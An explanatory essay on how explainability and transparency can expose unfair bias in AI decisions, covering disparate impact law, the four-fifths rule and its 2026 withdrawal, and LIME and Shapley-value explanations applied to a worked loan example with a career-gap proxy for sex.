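# Explainability and transparency as a check against unfair bias in AI decisions

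## What do unfair bias, transparency and explanation mean for an AI decision?

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand how an artificial intelligence (AI) system arrives at its outputs. Transparency is the wider practice of disclosing that an organisation uses such a system, how its makers built it and how it works. Lawmakers and the drafters of AI principles often treat both as safeguards against unfair bias, reasoning that someone who can see how a system turns inputs into outputs can also see whether it discriminates. This matters most for decisions that greatly affect someone's life, such as those about loans, jobs, medical care or welfare benefits. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warns that AI hiring tools can turn down qualified people "for reasons no one—including the employer—can adequately explain".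 She formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work.

Researchers have no settled vocabulary for unfair bias, transparency or explanation. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) catalogued definitions because the field's rapid growth had produced "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation".

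### From inputs to a decision

A model, the part of an AI system that makes predictions, is a mathematical function that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). For a loan, x might contain the applicant's income, debts and address, and f(x) might be a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of repayment. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator and its national institute for data science, distinguishes predictions (this applicant will not default), recommendations (you would like this article) and classifications (this email is spam). A language model is also such a function, with a prompt as input and text as output. An employer who pastes a CV into a chatbot and asks whether to interview the candidate is using one to assess a person.

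An output becomes a decision only when someone acts on it. A bank might set a threshold and approve every application with f(x) of at least 0.7. If software applies the threshold and sends the letter, the decision is fully automated. If a loan officer weighs the score against other information, the decision has a "human in the loop". The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute count both as AI decisions. This seems right, because a skewed score can affect the result either way.

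Providers rarely write f by hand. They collect past cases, choose a target (the quantity to predict) and let a training procedure adjust f until its outputs match the target in those cases as closely as possible. Bias can enter through the cases. A bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, so its data will include few people from any group its staff used to turn away. Bias can also enter through the target. An employer wants good workers but can measure only something like supervisors' ratings, and if supervisors rate women lower for the same work, a model that predicts the ratings perfectly will reproduce the gap. *Transparency and Explainability*, a teaching guide from the Alan Turing Institute, lists the translation of an aim into a measurable target as one point where structural bias enters, along with the choice of which inputs to include and how to group them. The guide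 also warns that people who use the output may rely on it too heavily or dismiss it out of distrust.

The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) treats the process as a loop that runs from the state of society through measurement and modelling to action, and back again through feedback. For example, when a bank refuses someone a loan, it gets no repayment record from that person to train its next model.

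Such a decision involves several parties. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has another firm develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a bank, an employer or a hospital. A loan officer who reads the system's score acts for the deployer. A user is a person who interacts with the system directly, such as by talking to a chatbot. An affected person is someone about whom the deployer makes a decision with the system's help, and who may never interact with the system or know that it exists. One organisation or person can hold two of these roles. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer, and a job applicant interviewed by a chatbot is both user and affected person.

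### Direct and indirect bias

Bias is unfair when a difference between groups lacks an adequate justification. A lender that refuses people who cannot repay, for example, has a good reason to treat applicants differently. Discrimination law determines which groups count through protected attributes, the characteristics on which it forbids discrimination. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy or maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin in employment, while other statutes cover age and disability.

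Direct bias is a difference in treatment that arises because the model uses a protected attribute itself. A credit model has direct bias if a woman's score rises when the bank changes only the field for sex. Deleting that field can still leave indirect bias, which is a difference in outcomes between groups that arises through proxies. A proxy is an input that is not a protected attribute but still lets a model treat groups differently. A US ZIP code, for example, can serve as a proxy where it correlates with race. The course notes in Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* call the belief that deleting the field cures bias a "folk theory", and use ZIP codes to explain why it is wrong.

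Suppose a model that never receives an applicant's ethnic group approves 70% of applicants from the north of a city and 40% of those from the south, whatever their group. If 80% of group A's applicants and 20% of group B's live in the north, group A's approval rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%, and group B's is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%. The groups' approval rates differ by 18 percentage points, even though two applicants from the same district have the same chance of approval.

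US lawyers draw a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), from the law firm Constangy, explains that disparate impact concerns policies that are neutral on their face but disproportionately harm a protected group. The Supreme Court unanimously adopted the idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. British equality law makes a comparable distinction between worse treatment because of a protected characteristic and worse impact on the people who have it.

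The legal and technical categories do not match exactly. Disparate treatment depends on the employer's reasons, so a manager who picks postcode as an input in order to keep out a racial group commits it, even though the model's bias operates through a proxy. For disparate impact, according to Mondaq's *EEOC to close investigations of disparate impact discrimination*, once a claimant has shown the unequal effect, the employer can defend the practice as relevant to the job and "consistent with business necessity". The claimant may still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative without the adverse effect. Finding indirect bias in a model can therefore support a disparate impact claim but does not settle it.

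### Measuring the difference between groups

The selection-rate ratio is the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the other group's rate. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on its hiring guidelines gives the example of an employer that hires 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%), a ratio of 30 ÷ 60 = 50%. Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), a ratio below four-fifths, or 80%, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The lender in the postcode example would also fall below this threshold, at 46 ÷ 64 = 72%.

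Four-fifths is a rule of thumb, and the EEOC gives cases where it misleads. An employer that hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women has a ratio of 10 ÷ 15 = 67%, but if it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, women would lead by 20% to 10%. The opposite error is more worrying, because when nearly everyone passes, the ratio can hide a large difference in rejection rates. If a ban on applicants with arrest records excludes 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people, the pass rates are 90% and 96%, and the ratio is 94%, well above four-fifths. Yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be excluded, and with a large enough sample the agencies would treat that as adverse impact.

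The rule is now losing its official standing. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. As late as May 2023, the EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023) addressed adverse impact from algorithms and AI in hiring. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced its opinion that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressed employers into racial discrimination. In its view, claimants must show that a specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome, which makes it more important to know which part of a process or model produced the gap. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the guidelines from federal personnel regulations on 31 July, as NT Lakis reported in *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* (2026). The Department of Labor's *Rescission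 of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* withdrew its copy of the guidelines from 26 October.

The EEOC has sent its own rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, which noted that the agency had not yet issued a final rule. Title VII remains in force, and anyone with the hiring records can still calculate the ratio. Constangy advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact.

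Selection rates do not take account of whether decisions were correct. True and false positive rates do, but calculating them requires data on what happened or would have happened. The true positive rate is the share of people meriting a favourable decision who receive one. If 50 applicants would repay a loan and the model approves 40 of them, the rate is 40 ÷ 50 = 80%. The false positive rate is the share of people not meriting a favourable decision who receive one anyway. If 50 applicants would default and the model approves 10 of them, the rate is 10 ÷ 50 = 20%. Readers need to check what "positive" means in each study, because in fraud detection or policing it usually means an accusation, so a high false positive rate harms people who are wrongly accused.

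Measures of fairness can conflict when groups differ in their base rate, the share of people who would repay, reoffend or fall ill. For example, 50 of 100 applicants in one group might repay a loan, compared with 20 of 100 in another. If a model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not in both groups, it approves 50 people from the first group and 32 from the second, a selection-rate ratio of 64%. Of those approved, 80% repay in the first group and 50% in the second.

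All of these tests compare groups. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them from individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar treatment, and from perceived fairness, which is a person's own judgement of how an organisation treated them. Measuring perceived fairness requires different instruments, such as psychological questionnaires, and the results may not agree with any formal measure. For example, an explanation could leave an applicant satisfied with a decision from a model that fails every test above.

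### Four kinds of transparency

UK data protection law requires organisations to handle personal data fairly and transparently. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* (2023), these two duties support each other, but fairness also depends on the overall impact on people, however well they understand what is happening. The ICO is now reviewing this guidance after a change in the law. Transparency itself has at least four meanings, which differ in what an organisation must disclose.

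The simplest form of transparency is disclosing that an AI is involved at all. Interaction disclosure means telling users in a chat window that they are dealing with an AI system and not a human being. Notice of use means telling people affected by a decision, such as loan or job applicants, that an AI system plays a part in it. Neither reveals anything about how the system works, but both matter because people who don't know that a system exists have no reason to ask about it.

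Documentation of the system covers where the training data came from, what the provider built the model to do, how accurate it is and the results of bias tests. The Alan Turing Institute calls this process-based explanation, meaning evidence that the people responsible followed good practice from design to use. A deployer needs the documentation before it buys a system, and a regulator needs it to check a provider's work. Most affected people would get little from the full documentation, but they do need the name of someone to contact for a human review, which the institute includes.

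An explanation of one decision gives the reasons for a particular output, such as why a loan applicant scored 0.62. The applicant needs it to spot a factual error, contest the result or learn what to change, and the loan officer needs it to judge whether to follow the score. The reasons for one refusal do not show how the model treated anyone else, so The Alan Turing Institute recommends that deployers add a comparison, such as whether a similar person of a different ethnicity or gender would have received the same decision.

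An account of the whole model describes how it behaves across all cases, including which inputs carry the most weight and in which direction. Some models are interpretable, meaning simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, and can serve as their own account. One example is a points table that adds 20 for a steady job and subtracts 15 for a missed payment. For more complex models and their individual decisions, people rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has made its decision. A post-hoc explanation can be clear and still be wrong about the model. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what produced the output. Accounts of the whole model are most useful to deployers and regulators, because they are responsible for the pattern of decisions and can compare the account with records of who was approved and who was refused.

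## Why should knowing how inputs lead to outputs expose discrimination?

Examining a model can reveal discrimination that questioning a person might miss. A manager accused of turning down women may lie about the reasons, and an honest manager may not know them. An investigator with access to a model can run it again with one input changed and see whether the decision changes. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) therefore concluded in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved, provided that the law makes organisations keep the right records.

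### Why people's reasons are hard to check

People often misjudge what influences them. In experiments that Kleinberg and colleagues cite, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people were less likely to help a stranger when others were nearby. Participants kept denying that the others had affected them, even though the researchers asked in every way they could think of. A manager who says that an applicant did not seem like a good worker may likewise be sincere but mistaken about what influenced that judgment.

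Statistics can show that discrimination exists without showing who is responsible. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago invented CVs that differed only in the name, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more calls for interview. That is strong evidence about employers in general, but it does not show that a particular employer rejected a particular person because of race. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man on death row in Georgia cited figures on race and capital sentencing, and the US Supreme Court required proof of discrimination in his own case. There is often too little data to compare similar applicants to a single firm. If the firm has hired ten people in five years and twenty qualifications might matter, there may be no two comparable candidates.

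A model removes some of these obstacles. Its outputs don't depend on whether its owner is candid, and an investigator can run the same applicant through it twice, once as a university graduate and once as a school leaver, or run thousands of applicants through it and compare the results by group.

### The trainer and the screener

Kleinberg and colleagues say that what people call "the algorithm" is usually two algorithms. The screener takes one applicant's details and returns a score. The trainer produces the screener from past cases. People choose which past cases, target and inputs the trainer uses. Kleinberg and colleagues look for discrimination mainly in these choices, because the screener follows from them more or less mechanically.

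A police force that hires officers by algorithm has to state whether it wants to predict arrests or good relations with residents, and that choice changes which officers it hires. A chief who hires by instinct can leave that choice unstated. An algorithm's stated target can also become evidence. If an employer claims that it chose to predict punctuality because it values that trait most, a court can compare the claim with years of appraisals and promotions.

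The harder task is to work out where a difference between groups comes from. In an appendix, Kleinberg and colleagues split the gap in average scores into four parts. In slightly simplified notation, let T be applicants' true performance, M the measure of performance that the designer chose as the target, B the best possible prediction of M from the available inputs, and S the score that the trained model gives. Let gap(·) be the advantaged group's average minus the disadvantaged group's. Then:

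gap(S) = gap(T) + [gap(M) − gap(T)] + [gap(B) − gap(M)] + [gap(S) − gap(B)]

Suppose men's true performance averages 2 points higher than women's, perhaps because of unequal training earlier in life. The employer uses supervisors' ratings as the model's target, and these average 7 points higher for men. The gap is 8 points in the best prediction from the available inputs and 12 in the model's actual scores. Of those 12 points, 2 come from differences outside the system, 5 from the target, 1 from the inputs and 4 from how the model was trained.

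An investigator can test each source separately:

- **Target.** Retrain the model to predict another outcome that the firm recorded, such as sales instead of ratings, and see how the gap changes.
- **Inputs.** Compare them with what similar firms collect. An employer that records which school applicants attended, but not how well they did there, will underrate good students from poor schools.
- **Training data.** Compare the past cases with the firm's whole pool of applicants. If a manager hired only women who interviewed badly, the data will understate how well women in general would perform.
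- **Screening rule.** Train a fresh model from the same data and target. If it is much more accurate than the firm's, the firm either did careless work or tampered with the rule.

The equation always holds, since the middle terms cancel, but investigators cannot fill in all the numbers because nobody observes true performance. They can measure how much the gap changes when the target switches from ratings to sales, but they have to argue that sales are closer to true performance. Dividing the gap into bias in the system and differences outside it therefore depends partly on judgement.

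Kleinberg and colleagues stress that all of this depends on organisations storing the training data, the target and the model, and letting investigators examine and experiment with them. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Some systems, such as those that place online advertisements, retrain so often that their owners may keep no usable snapshot. Public agencies often buy models from firms that want to keep the workings secret. Kleinberg and colleagues think record-keeping duties could be worth the cost, and point out that after the 2008 financial crisis US law required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market.

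### A loan model that never receives the applicant's sex

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, half of them women. Of the women, 40% have a career gap, compared with 10% of the men. The lender's model does not receive the applicant's sex. It rejects everyone with a career gap and approves 80% of the rest.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| With a career gap (all refused) | 200 | 50 |
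| Without a career gap | 300 | 450 |
| Approved (80% of those without a gap) | 240 | 360 |
| Approval rate | 48% | 72% |

The selection-rate ratio is 48 ÷ 72 = 0.67, well below four-fifths. Yet the model has no direct bias, because it never uses the applicant's recorded sex. If an investigator changes that field on every application, no decision changes.

Changing the career gap gives a different result. If applicants with a gap otherwise resemble the rest, deleting the gap from their records makes the model approve 160 of the 200 women and 40 of the 50 men it had refused. The approval rate for both groups is then 80%. The whole difference of 24 percentage points therefore comes through the career gap, which acts as a proxy for sex. Access to the model made this discovery possible, but the investigator also had to choose the right input to change and know which applicants were women, which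 the lender may not have recorded.

A deeper weakness of the test that changes only the recorded sex is that it compares a woman who has a career gap with an imaginary man who has the same gap, although men in this example are only a quarter as likely to have one. Deck and colleagues object that such comparisons ignore how a protected attribute relates to a person's other circumstances. They cite the argument that these comparisons treat differences between groups as the result of personal choice and leave out structural injustice.

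Whether the lender is acting unfairly depends first on whether a career gap predicts default. Suppose 10% of borrowers default whether or not they have a gap. Then 180 of the 200 women refused for a gap would have repaid, as would 45 of the 50 men, and the lender has no good reason for its rule.

Now suppose that women with a gap default at a rate of 20%, twice that of other applicants. The lender then has a reason for its rule, although 160 of those 200 women would still have repaid. A more detailed input might serve it better. Perhaps half of the women took time off to look after children and default at the ordinary 10%, while the other half default at 30%. If the lender asked the reason for the gap and treated the 100 mothers like applicants without one, it would approve 80 of them. Women's approval rate would rise to 64%. If none of the men's gaps were for childcare, men's approval rate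 would stay at 72%, and the ratio of women's rate to men's would be 0.89. The original rule would then look much harder to defend, even though it rests on a real statistical pattern.

To choose between these possibilities, an investigator needs to know how people with career gaps repay their loans. A lender that has always refused them has no such records. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem and consider it serious and neglected. Even an accurate description of the model will not help, though records from before the rule or from another lender might.

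The same researchers show that using sex as an input can make a model fairer, even though the model then fails the sex-change test. Suppose managers' ratings are informative about men, but the managers give every woman the lowest mark. A model without access to sex must interpret the ratings the same way for everyone, so it underrates women. A model with access can disregard the ratings for women. In a simulation of college admissions, using data on 4,274 white and 469 Black students, Kleinberg and colleagues held the share of admitted students with low college grades at 14%. Black students made up 7% of those admitted by a model that ignored race and 19% of those admitted by one that used it. The researchers expected US courts to be very uncomfortable with such a model. Finding that a model uses a protected attribute may therefore settle a legal question without showing whom the model harms.

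### Why publishing the code is not enough

None of this requires reading the code. Kleinberg and colleagues note that it is mathematically impossible, in general, to determine what a program will do by reading it, so an investigator has to run it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

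Source code is insufficient partly because machine learning code contains the training method, not the rule learned from the data. The loan model's code might be a few lines that call a standard training procedure and never mention career gaps. Experts can also miss serious faults in ordinary code. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* cites Heartbleed, a security flaw introduced into widely used public software in 2011. Hundreds of thousands of web servers used that software, but nobody identified the flaw until 2014.

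Publishing a rule also does not prove that an organisation used it in a particular case, as Kroll and colleagues point out, and the rule may have changed since. Publication can also do harm, because knowing what triggers an audit could help tax cheats avoid one, and a full record of lending decisions would expose applicants' finances.

They use cryptography to show why disclosure is often unnecessary. Before making any decisions, a lender could publish a commitment to its model, which, like a sealed envelope, hides the model from outsiders and prevents the lender from swapping it later. The lender could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that the committed model produced the announced decisions, without revealing the model. The same technique could prove that the model does not use an applicant's sex.

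That proof would be valid for the loan model, but women would still have an approval rate of 48%. Kroll and colleagues accept that applying a rule consistently does not make it a good rule, and that policymakers have to decide which properties a system should have before anyone can certify them. Their tools address the suspicion that an official singled someone out on a whim, but they help with indirect bias only once somebody has defined it precisely enough to check.

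The same article questions how much investigators can learn from inputs and outputs alone. In one study of online advertising, changing a user's stated gender changed the advertisements shown, including those for well-paid jobs, but the researchers could not identify the mechanism. This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' demand for the data and the target as well as the model. The objections to publishing code do not imply that these systems cannot be understood. Kroll, the article's lead author, argued explicitly against that view in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018).

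### From knowing a rule to judging it

Suppose the investigator can see everything about how the model works and finds that it simply refuses anyone with a career gap. Someone still has to decide whether that rule is acceptable. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argued in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that people usually decide this by intuition, often without noticing. They separate two problems that calls for explanation tend to merge. A model is inscrutable if people cannot follow its rules even when they can inspect them. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot see why they should hold. A good description of the rules solves the first problem, but it does not show why the rules should hold.

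Intuition sometimes works very well for spotting a model's errors. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia had associated asthma with lower risk. Anyone with a little medical knowledge could see that something was wrong. Patients with asthma did better in the data because they monitored their breathing, came to hospital sooner and received more intensive treatment. Doctors could catch the error because the model was simple enough to inspect.

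Most odd patterns are hard to interpret. A study of employees found that those who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. The chief analytics officer of the company involved in the study suggested that such people make active, informed choices. That may be right, but the pattern may also be a coincidence, or the browser may stand in for something else, such as age or education. Selbst and Barocas report that, when writing about a model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, they disagreed about which animal was in the snow, though either version would have been equally convincing.

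A loan officer may see a career gap as a sign of unstable income, while a campaigner may see it as a sign of motherhood. Both interpretations are plausible, but neither shows whether people with career gaps repay their loans. Intuition can even be misleading here, because people tend to accept patterns that match what they already believe, including their prejudices.

A regulator can respond by accepting only inputs with an understandable connection to the outcome. Selbst and Barocas describe a Federal Reserve bulletin that recommended a "nexus" between each input and creditworthiness. Such a rule would exclude a borrower's choice of browser, but it could also exclude valid patterns that nobody has yet explained. It would probably still allow the career gap. Accepting every pattern that is not plainly absurd would also allow it.

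They propose that organisations document the goals, constraints and rejected options behind a model's design. A lender that wants to minimise defaults will choose a different target from one that wants to maximise profit, and may collect different data from one that hopes to reach people other lenders overlook. In the loan example, such a record could show whether the lender compared career gaps with repayments, or considered asking applicants why they had a gap.

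This is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues propose, since both approaches direct attention to the people who made the choices, but the two rely on different evidence. Documents can contain reasons that no experiment on the model would recover, but they depend on the honesty of whoever writes them. Experiments on stored data avoid that problem, although someone still has to say what result would count as unfair. An investigator would benefit from asking for both.

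### What helps an investigator and what helps the person refused

Writers on explanation often switch between these two audiences without saying so. Deck and colleagues analysed 175 articles, drawing on a September 2022 database search, and found seven recurring claims about how explainable AI benefits fairness. The broadest is that explainable AI brings about fairness in some general sense. Three concern formal measures: explanations help people report unfairness, trace its sources and reduce it. The other three concern human judgement: explanations inform people's views of whether a system is fair, improve those views, and let people build their own ideas of fairness into a system.

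The survey found many of the claims vague. Some articles treated explainability as a precondition for fairness, although anyone can compare approval rates without it. Others gave no ethical reason why using a protected attribute was wrong in the case at hand, or overstated what the methods can do. Some researchers also wrongly took a low weight on a protected attribute as a guarantee of equal approval rates. The loan model gives sex no weight, yet women's approval rate is two-thirds of men's.

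The claim that access helps an investigator holds up fairly well against these criticisms. An investigator can find the difference in approval rates from the rates alone. Access to the lender's model and data helps the investigator trace that difference to the career gap, then compare the rule with repayments and try out alternatives to see whether the lender could have avoided it.

An explanation can help the person refused, but it is much less useful for exposing discrimination. A lender might truthfully tell a woman that it refused her because of a career gap and would have approved her without one. She could use this explanation to correct a mistaken record or to argue that a gap should not count. But a man with a career gap would receive the same explanation, and hers would not reveal that the rule excludes, say, four times as many women as men. Kroll and colleagues observe that people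 can examine discrimination only across individuals.

Selbst and Barocas accept that advice on how to get a better result next time can be useful, but they say it leaves the rules unquestioned and moves responsibility from the designers to the people they turn down. Such advice would not help the woman in this case either, because she cannot undo a career gap.

She also depends on what the lender chooses to tell her. Deck and colleagues cite an experimental study in which Jean-Marie John-Mathews showed that providers have an incentive to pick the explanation least likely to reveal unfairness. They also cite Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan's formal proof that someone who receives a single explanation from a remote system cannot tell whether it is truthful. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, argue that lawmakers who want transparency gain very little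 from explainable AI. Babic and Cohen would rather face the trade-offs of interpretable models openly, including a possible loss of accuracy.

Individual explanations can still give investigators a starting point. If a regulator or a campaign group collects fifty refusal letters from women and most mention career gaps, it has a good idea of which input to vary first when testing the lender's model. It can run that test if the lender has kept the data and the model and has to hand them over.

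## How do explanation methods work, and what does each show of a biased model?

Explanation methods fall into four families. An interpretable model is its own explanation. Feature attribution divides an output among the inputs, a counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have reversed the decision, and an example-based explanation points to similar cases. The hypothetical lender from the previous section refuses everyone with a career gap and approves 80% of other applicants, using a model that isn't given applicants' sex. Methods from all four families can describe that model correctly, but most of the descriptions don't mention sex.

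### Interpretable models

The simplest interpretable models add up a contribution from each input. As Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) set out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the field, a linear model has this form:

y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

Here y is the output, a₀ is a starting value, each x is an input and each k is that input's weight. A training procedure picks the weights that best match past cases. If the provider rounds the weights to whole numbers, the result is a points score. The lender's score might give 40 points for a stable income, 30 for a clean payment record and −70 for a career gap, with approval at 40. A woman with a stable income, a clean record and a gap gets 40 + 30 − 70 = 0, but without the gap she would get 70.

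A rule list applies conditions in order and stops at the first one that holds. The lender's list would refuse anyone with a career gap, then anyone without a stable income, and approve everyone else. It makes the same decisions as the points score. A generalised additive model is slightly more flexible than the points score because it replaces each weight with a curve. A two-month gap might then lower an applicant's score slightly and a two-year gap lower it a lot, and the deployer can plot the curve to see where the penalty begins.

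A refused woman who receives the score sheet can check the lender's arithmetic and see that nothing else in her record could have outweighed the gap. The deployer can see that the same is true for every applicant with a gap. But the sheet doesn't show that 40% of women and only 10% of men have a gap, so the deployer still has to count how many applicants of each sex have one.

Weights are also harder to interpret when inputs overlap, as Mumuni and Mumuni warn. Suppose the lender also records months in the current job, which tend to be few after a career gap. Training could put the whole penalty on the gap or split it between the two inputs, and the model's decisions would be almost the same. A deployer who looks for one large penalty that falls mainly on women could miss two moderate ones.

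### LIME

A neural network or a combination of several hundred decision trees has no short list of weights to inspect. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, produces one for a single case. The name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and the method needs only the ability to run the model:

1. Make many variants of the applicant's record by changing some of its entries at random.
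2. Run the model on each variant and note the output.
3. Give each variant a weight that is larger the closer it is to the real record.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few inputs to these weighted results, and report its coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, z is a variant and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of inputs. The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the real record x. The analyst chooses σ, which sets how far from the applicant the method looks.

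In a simplified version of the lender's model with two inputs, career gap and sex, the output is the applicant's chance of approval. That chance is 0 with a gap and 0.8 without one, and the model ignores sex. For a refused woman with a gap, the output is therefore 0 for every variant of her record that keeps the gap and 0.8 for every variant that removes it, whatever the entry for sex. The line g = 0.8 − 0.8 × gap fits these results perfectly, so LIME would report −0.8 for the gap and 0 for sex.

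She learns that she was refused the loan because of the gap. A deployer can learn more by running LIME on many cases, particularly when the model relies on something nobody expected. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly sorted 94% of posts outside its training data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An employer might discover in the same way that its CV screener marks down CVs that name a women's college.

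### Shapley values

The other widely used form of feature attribution comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied it to models and called the result SHAP. The inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output.

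The method starts with none of the applicant's inputs known and reveals them one at a time. Each time, it notes how far the expected output moves. Because the movement can depend on the order, the method averages over every possible order. For a model with d inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the expected output when only those inputs are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Shapley proved that this is the only formula that meets four conditions: the values add up to the total, interchangeable players receive equal shares, a player who never changes the total receives nothing, and a player's share in two games combined is the sum of its shares in each. With 20 inputs there are over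 a million sets, so software usually samples orders or uses shortcuts designed for a particular kind of model.

The formula does not specify how to calculate v(S). A model needs a complete record to produce an output, so the analyst has to fill in the unknown inputs. The analyst can draw them from all applicants or only from those who match the known inputs. The choice matters for the refused woman because women are more likely to have a gap.

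| What is known about her | Expected output, filled in independently | Expected output, filled in conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Career gap only | 0 | 0 |
| Sex only | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The columns differ only in the cell where her sex alone is known. Independent filling draws her career history from all 1,000 applicants, 75% of whom have no gap, which gives 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. Conditional filling draws it from the 500 women, 60% of whom have no gap, which gives 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48.

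The two inputs can be revealed in two orders. With independent filling, revealing the gap lowers the expected output from 0.60 to 0 in either order, and revealing her sex does not change it, so the attribution is −0.60 for the gap and 0 for sex.

With conditional filling, the order matters. If the gap comes first, it again accounts for −0.60 and sex for nothing. If sex comes first, the expected output falls from 0.60 to 0.48, a change of −0.12, and the gap then takes it from 0.48 to 0. The averages are:

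- Career gap: (−0.60 − 0.48) ÷ 2 = −0.54
- Sex: (0 − 0.12) ÷ 2 = −0.06

Both pairs add up to −0.60, the full distance between her output and the average. The model, the applicant and the formula are the same, but sex appears in only one explanation because of how the analyst filled in a missing value. A refused man with a gap would get −0.66 for the gap and +0.06 for sex under conditional filling.

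The −0.06 means that someone who knew only that she was a woman would expect a lower output, since more women have gaps. It does not show that the model used her sex. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the disagreement over whether such an input deserves any credit as the "indirect influence" debate.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for independent filling. It treats attribution as a question about what causes the model's output, and changing the entry for sex would not change the lender's output. The main objection is that independent filling can create people who could not exist, such as an 18-year-old with 20 years in the same job, and the model's output for them may mean little.

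Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between independent and conditional filling should depend on the purpose. They trained a model on records from a lending website and ranked each applicant's inputs by both methods. They then set the inputs to their average values one by one, starting with the highest ranked. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the rankings from independent filling, because conditional filling gives some credit to inputs the model does not use. An applicant who wants to know what to change is therefore better off with the independent-filling values, −0.60 and 0.

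Conditional filling is more useful to someone looking for proxies. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from four inputs, including waist size but not body mass index. Body mass index still received credit under conditional filling because it is correlated with the inputs the model did use. They suggest that an analyst could detect reliance on an excluded protected attribute in the same way, but concede that simpler checks of correlation would also work. In the loan example, comparing how many women and men have career gaps is easier than calculating −0.06.

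In everyday use, sex would probably not appear in the explanation at all, because the lender's model does not take it as an input and an analyst would have to add it deliberately. Independent filling is also much simpler to compute, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). SHAP's current software for tree-based models uses independent filling by default if the analyst supplies background data. Otherwise it uses the number of training cases that followed each branch of the trees. This method takes some account of correlations, but it still gives sex a value of 0 if the model never branches on it.

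Sarpong and Commey (2026) reviewed 105 works for *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They want researchers to report their assumptions alongside the numbers. The comparison group is one such assumption. If the analyst draws the missing inputs only from women, the refused woman's starting point is 0.48 and the gap's attribution is −0.48, but drawing them only from men changes the attribution to −0.72. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) uses this sensitivity to measure bias by explaining the same person's output against each group's typical profile and recording how much the explanations differ. In the loan example, the two values differ by 0.24, which equals the difference between men's and women's approval rates.

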